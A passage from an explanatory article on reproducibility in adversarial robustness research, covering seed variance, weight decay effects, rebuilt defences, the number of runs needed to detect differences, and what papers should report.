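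Canale's exponent may also not hold for larger models. Extending the line to 260 billion parameters, a hundred times the largest model in the fit, would give a defence share of about 0.005%. In a separate study, he trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to stop choosing answers that express risky goals, such as seeking power. The compute needed grew with an exponent of 0.48 over all sizes, but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A line fitted mostly to small models would have underestimated the compute needed for large ones.

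For chat models, Canale proposes a target that also limits refusals of harmless requests and loss of capability. Checking that a model meets the limit on refusals takes many test requests. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmless requests, and a model that refuses none in a test of that size could still have a true refusal rate as high as 7%.

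## Can small differences between defences be reproduced?

When researchers repeat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same code and settings, robust accuracy usually changes by a few tenths of a point, so a gain of one or two points is unlikely to be due to chance. Changes in the settings matter much more. On one network, changing the weight decay moved robust accuracy by almost six points without extra compute. A group that rebuilt a published method from scratch got a result 3.7 points below the original.

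### Random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights, the order of the images, the random crops and the noise at the start of each attack. To measure its effect, researchers train several times with the same settings but different seeds, then compute the standard deviation of the results, which measures their spread.

The table compares repeated runs by Gowal and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues with five runs reported in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025). Those five runs used CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

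| Source | Setting | Runs | Spread, attacked images | Spread, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | 10 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, extra photographs | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, a million generated images | 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100-LT | 5 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

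Tack and colleagues found a similar spread, 0.14 points, for consistency regularization. Accuracy on unaltered images can vary much more. With CIFAR-10 alone, its spread was five times that of robust accuracy, so a claim that a new defence preserves one more point of accuracy on unaltered images takes more runs to support.

Some methods are far less stable, like the single-step training with a spread of over five points in Pan and Yao's benchmark. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) has a more extreme example from another field. It compares BECON and RepNoise, two defences meant to stop people from retraining an openly released model for harmful purposes. The harmful scores below are for an attacker who retrains the model for 20 epochs, and lower is better:

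| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |

With only the first seed, RepNoise would have won by almost 12 points. Averaged over the three runs, it loses by about 7, but three runs are too few to settle the ranking when one method varies this much. They are enough to show that RepNoise is unreliable, which matters to anyone who plans to train it only once.

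In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found large variation in certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% ordinary accuracy, and gave the verification program five minutes for each of 100 test images. At a limit of 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a spread of 28.9 points. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the spread was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the limit.

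Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. All these improvements are smaller than 11.8 points, but the comparison is not quite fair because Le and Cao trained their networks without any defence. Networks trained to be easy to verify may vary much less. Still, without confidence intervals, readers of those papers can't tell whether the improvements exceed the variation between runs.

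### Choosing a lucky seed

If results vary with the random seed, a researcher can train several models and publish the best. For normally distributed results, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, reporting the best of five runs for the researcher's own method and a single run for the baseline inflates the method's advantage by about 0.27 points on average. Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two runs, which adds at most 0.13 points on average, and about the same amount to every setting they compare.

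A random seed that gives good results on one set of images may not do so on another. Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan, which found that seeds with higher ordinary accuracy on one set of test images did no better on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%. For certified robustness, Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and found a correlation of at least 96.6% on MNIST, but as low as 31.1% on the Mars pictures. Some networks are therefore really easier to verify than others, but on the Mars task much of the apparent advantage came from the choice of images.

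### Training settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) lists the settings that 21 adversarial training methods used on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256, and the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3. Only two of the 21 stopped training early to prevent overfitting.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, also differed between methods. Four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues tested all three values with plain PGD training on WideResNet-34-10. They trained for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

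| Weight decay | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Lowering weight decay from the highest value to the lowest reduced accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed the drop. All three runs used the same number of passes, so matching the training budget does not prevent this kind of unfair comparison.

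Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues therefore tried lowering the learning rate earlier, before overfitting began, and the highest weight decay still gave the most robust network.

Different weight decays can even reverse the ranking of two defences. Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES with two of these values, and the AutoAttack results on the same network were:

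| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. If TRADES has the lower weight decay and plain training the higher, TRADES trails by about 1.3 points. With the values swapped, it leads by 5.1. The mismatch that puts TRADES behind is realistic, because the original TRADES code used 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. Weight decay may be another reason why Rice and colleagues found no advantage for TRADES while Gowal and colleagues did.

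The effect of batch size also depends on the learning rate. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 512 images and kept the same learning rate, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. It fell only to 55.49% when they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Gowal and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they doubled the batch size, so the effect depends on the rest of the setup. Smaller changes can improve accuracy about as much as many published defences do. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than full probability, raised accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 from 48.51% to as much as 49.24%, with no extra passes.

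The best weight decay may also depend on the length of training. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 1.1 points under AutoAttack for fast single-step training over 15 epochs, compared with 3.5 for plain PGD training over 110 epochs, probably because a short run has less time to overfit. Someone who halves a baseline's training should therefore retune the weight decay. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

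Outside image classification, even the method of choosing a network's initial weights can affect its robustness. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports robustness gaps of up to 50% between initialization methods in networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

Some settings make a model look more robust than it is. A large WideResNet that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under stronger attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that Li and colleagues found a similar problem with TRADES for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight. A second group using slightly different settings could therefore fail to reproduce an apparent gain in robustness.

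### Rebuilding a published defence

Retesting a released model gives nearly the same result. Gowal and colleagues tested the plain PGD model of Rice and colleagues with their own set of attacks and measured 53.38% robust accuracy, compared with 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard. For a model that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra photographs, the figures were 59.47% and 59.53%.

Gowal and colleagues also retrained both kinds of model in different software. The plain model reached 52.91% robust accuracy, about half a point below the original, and the model with extra photographs reached 59.45%, almost the same as the original. Independent groups can therefore reproduce robust accuracy closely, at least for well-known recipes.

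Debenedetti and colleagues were less successful at reproducing a more complicated recipe, which trains a WideResNet-70-16 for 400 epochs on a million generated images, using TRADES with a ten-step attack and weight averaging. The original paper reports 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their version reached 59.92%. The gap is about ten times the typical difference between two seeds, so chance can't explain it.

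They had written the training code from scratch, guided by the papers' descriptions and the released code. They also followed another developer's advice on details, such as not updating the normalisation layers' statistics while computing the attack. They checked the code and settings carefully but still couldn't find the cause. They concluded that details of the recipe may make it sensitive to small changes in the training setup, though they accept that an exact reproduction may be possible.

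Other published results suggest that the original figure is attainable. Wang and colleagues list two other papers that trained the same network on a million generated images. One reports 63.74% after 400 epochs and the other 64.20% after 800. An unnoticed difference in the new code could therefore plausibly explain the lower result. That would be consistent with the claim that the recipe is sensitive, since a recipe that loses 3.7 points through a detail nobody can find is hard to use as a baseline.

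A group that rebuilds a baseline and gets a result 3.7 points too low could easily publish a new defence with an apparent gain of three points. Comparing the rebuilt baseline's result with the published one is a simple safeguard. If they differ, the group can run the original code or at least report both figures.

Reimplementing a defence also takes a lot of work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier team spent five times as long reimplementing a set of defences as testing them.

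Organised attempts to reproduce published work cover many papers but rarely confirm or rule out differences of one or two percentage points. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes a NeurIPS challenge in which participants signed up to reproduce 173 papers. The organisers chose not to summarise the results as a reproducibility score because most reports were too nuanced.

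*[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning* repeated a 2021 study that found adversarial training protects some classes much better than others and proposed ways to reduce the gap. The rerun had about ten GPU hours on a free online service, so it used a much smaller network and dataset. Adversarial training again favoured some classes, and giving the weak classes more weight in the loss again reduced the gap. But training the weakest classes against larger perturbations did not make them more robust. The rerun broadly supports most of the original conclusions, but the setups are too different to compare the sizes of the effects.

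### How many runs are needed?

Suppose two defences have the same spread s between runs and a true difference d in average robust accuracy. The number of runs needed for each is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The factor of 2 is there because both averages vary.

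For a spread of 0.23 points and a difference of 0.5, the formula gives 15.7 × 0.2116 = 3.3, so each method needs four runs. The table lists the number of runs needed for spreads of 0.12 (Wang and colleagues), 0.23 (Gowal and colleagues) and 0.62 (Pan and Yao, for GradAlign). The smallest entry is two because spread cannot be estimated from a single run.

| True difference | Spread 0.12 | Spread 0.23 | Spread 0.62 |
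|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 points | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.25 points | 4 | 14 | 97 |
| 0.1 points | 23 | 84 | 604 |

The number of runs grows with the square of the spread, so halving the difference quadruples the work.

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small because it assumes the researchers know the spread. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need about one more run per method. Four runs then give only about a 72% chance of detecting the half-point difference, and reaching 80% takes five. Three runs per method, as in Pan and Yao's benchmark, can reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 points at a spread of 0.23.

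A spread taken from another paper is only an estimate. Ten runs with a spread of 0.23 are consistent with a true spread anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.42. At 0.42, detecting a half-point difference would take 12 runs per method instead of four.

Some differences are too small to confirm with a reasonable number of runs. Halving the epochs of consistency regularization lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.07 points, with a spread of 0.14. Confirming a loss that small would take 63 runs of each length, which together need as many passes as 189 runs of plain training. A more useful test is whether the loss is smaller than an amount that matters, such as half a point. If the true loss is close to 0.07 points, three runs of each length would usually be enough for that test.

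Many groups have enough compute for only one run. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't report confidence intervals because training one of their largest models takes more than 16 days on four graphics cards, or over 1,500 GPU hours. Five runs each of two such defences would take more than 15,000 GPU hours. Wang and colleagues instead repeated one setting and used the spread of its results as a guide to the others. This is sensible for similar methods, but it can fail for a method that is less stable than the one they repeated.

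If the standard deviation between runs is 0.23 points, a borrowed figure, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.64 points only 5% of the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.9 points for the observed difference to have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. A single run of each method can therefore support a claimed difference of two points, provided that the settings are fair, but not one of half a point.

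The test images add another uncertainty. With 10,000 images and robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one measurement is half a percentage point. Part of this error cancels when both defences are tested on the same images, but a small lead on the CIFAR-10 test set might still disappear on a new set of photographs. Training with more seeds does not reduce this uncertainty or correct a poorly chosen weight decay.

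### What a paper should report

A paper that compares defences at equal training cost should include:

- the training budget of every method, in passes and in hours on named hardware;
- a learning-rate schedule for each budget, compressed so that it finishes with the run;
- a baseline with the same augmentation and the same rule for choosing the checkpoint as the new method;
- robust accuracy at two or more budgets;
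- the number of seeds and the result of every run;
- the search budget of each method, including failed settings;
- the code, with all training settings;
- the weights of the models that the researchers tested.

Most of this takes little extra compute, except for the additional budgets and seeds. For a defence that doubles the passes per update, a full comparison trains both methods at the baseline's usual budget and at twice that budget. One seed of each takes as much compute as six ordinary baseline runs, and five seeds take as much as 30. A group without that much compute could use several seeds on a small network and a single seed on the large one.

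Conference rules cover part of the list. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they leave out its checklist. The checklist includes questions about error bars, about the hardware, memory and running time needed for each experiment, and about whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments. These questions cover hours, seeds and some of the search budget, but authors can answer all of them fully and still give their new method twice the baseline's compute. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not require it.

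Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the full source code, because a conference paper is usually too short to describe every detail of a defence. They also recommend releasing the exact trained model used in the evaluation, along with a one-line script that runs the defence on a given input. Other groups can then test the model with new attacks without retraining it, which matters most when training takes a lot of compute.

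Their checklist is mainly about attacks and has no item on training compute or the number of training runs. Following it would help show whether a model is as robust as a paper claims, but not whether that robustness came from the new idea or the extra compute. To test this, other researchers need the training code as well as the weights, so they can train the baseline with more compute.

*Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024) calls for common benchmarks, datasets and evaluation protocols in adversarial robustness. Standard settings would remove many accidental differences, but they can disadvantage some methods, as in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

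Researchers also need a place to publish reruns that find no difference. NeurIPS (2026) now lists "Negative Results" among the contribution types that authors can choose for a submission. A rerun in which plain adversarial training matches a newer defence at equal training cost seems to fit that category.
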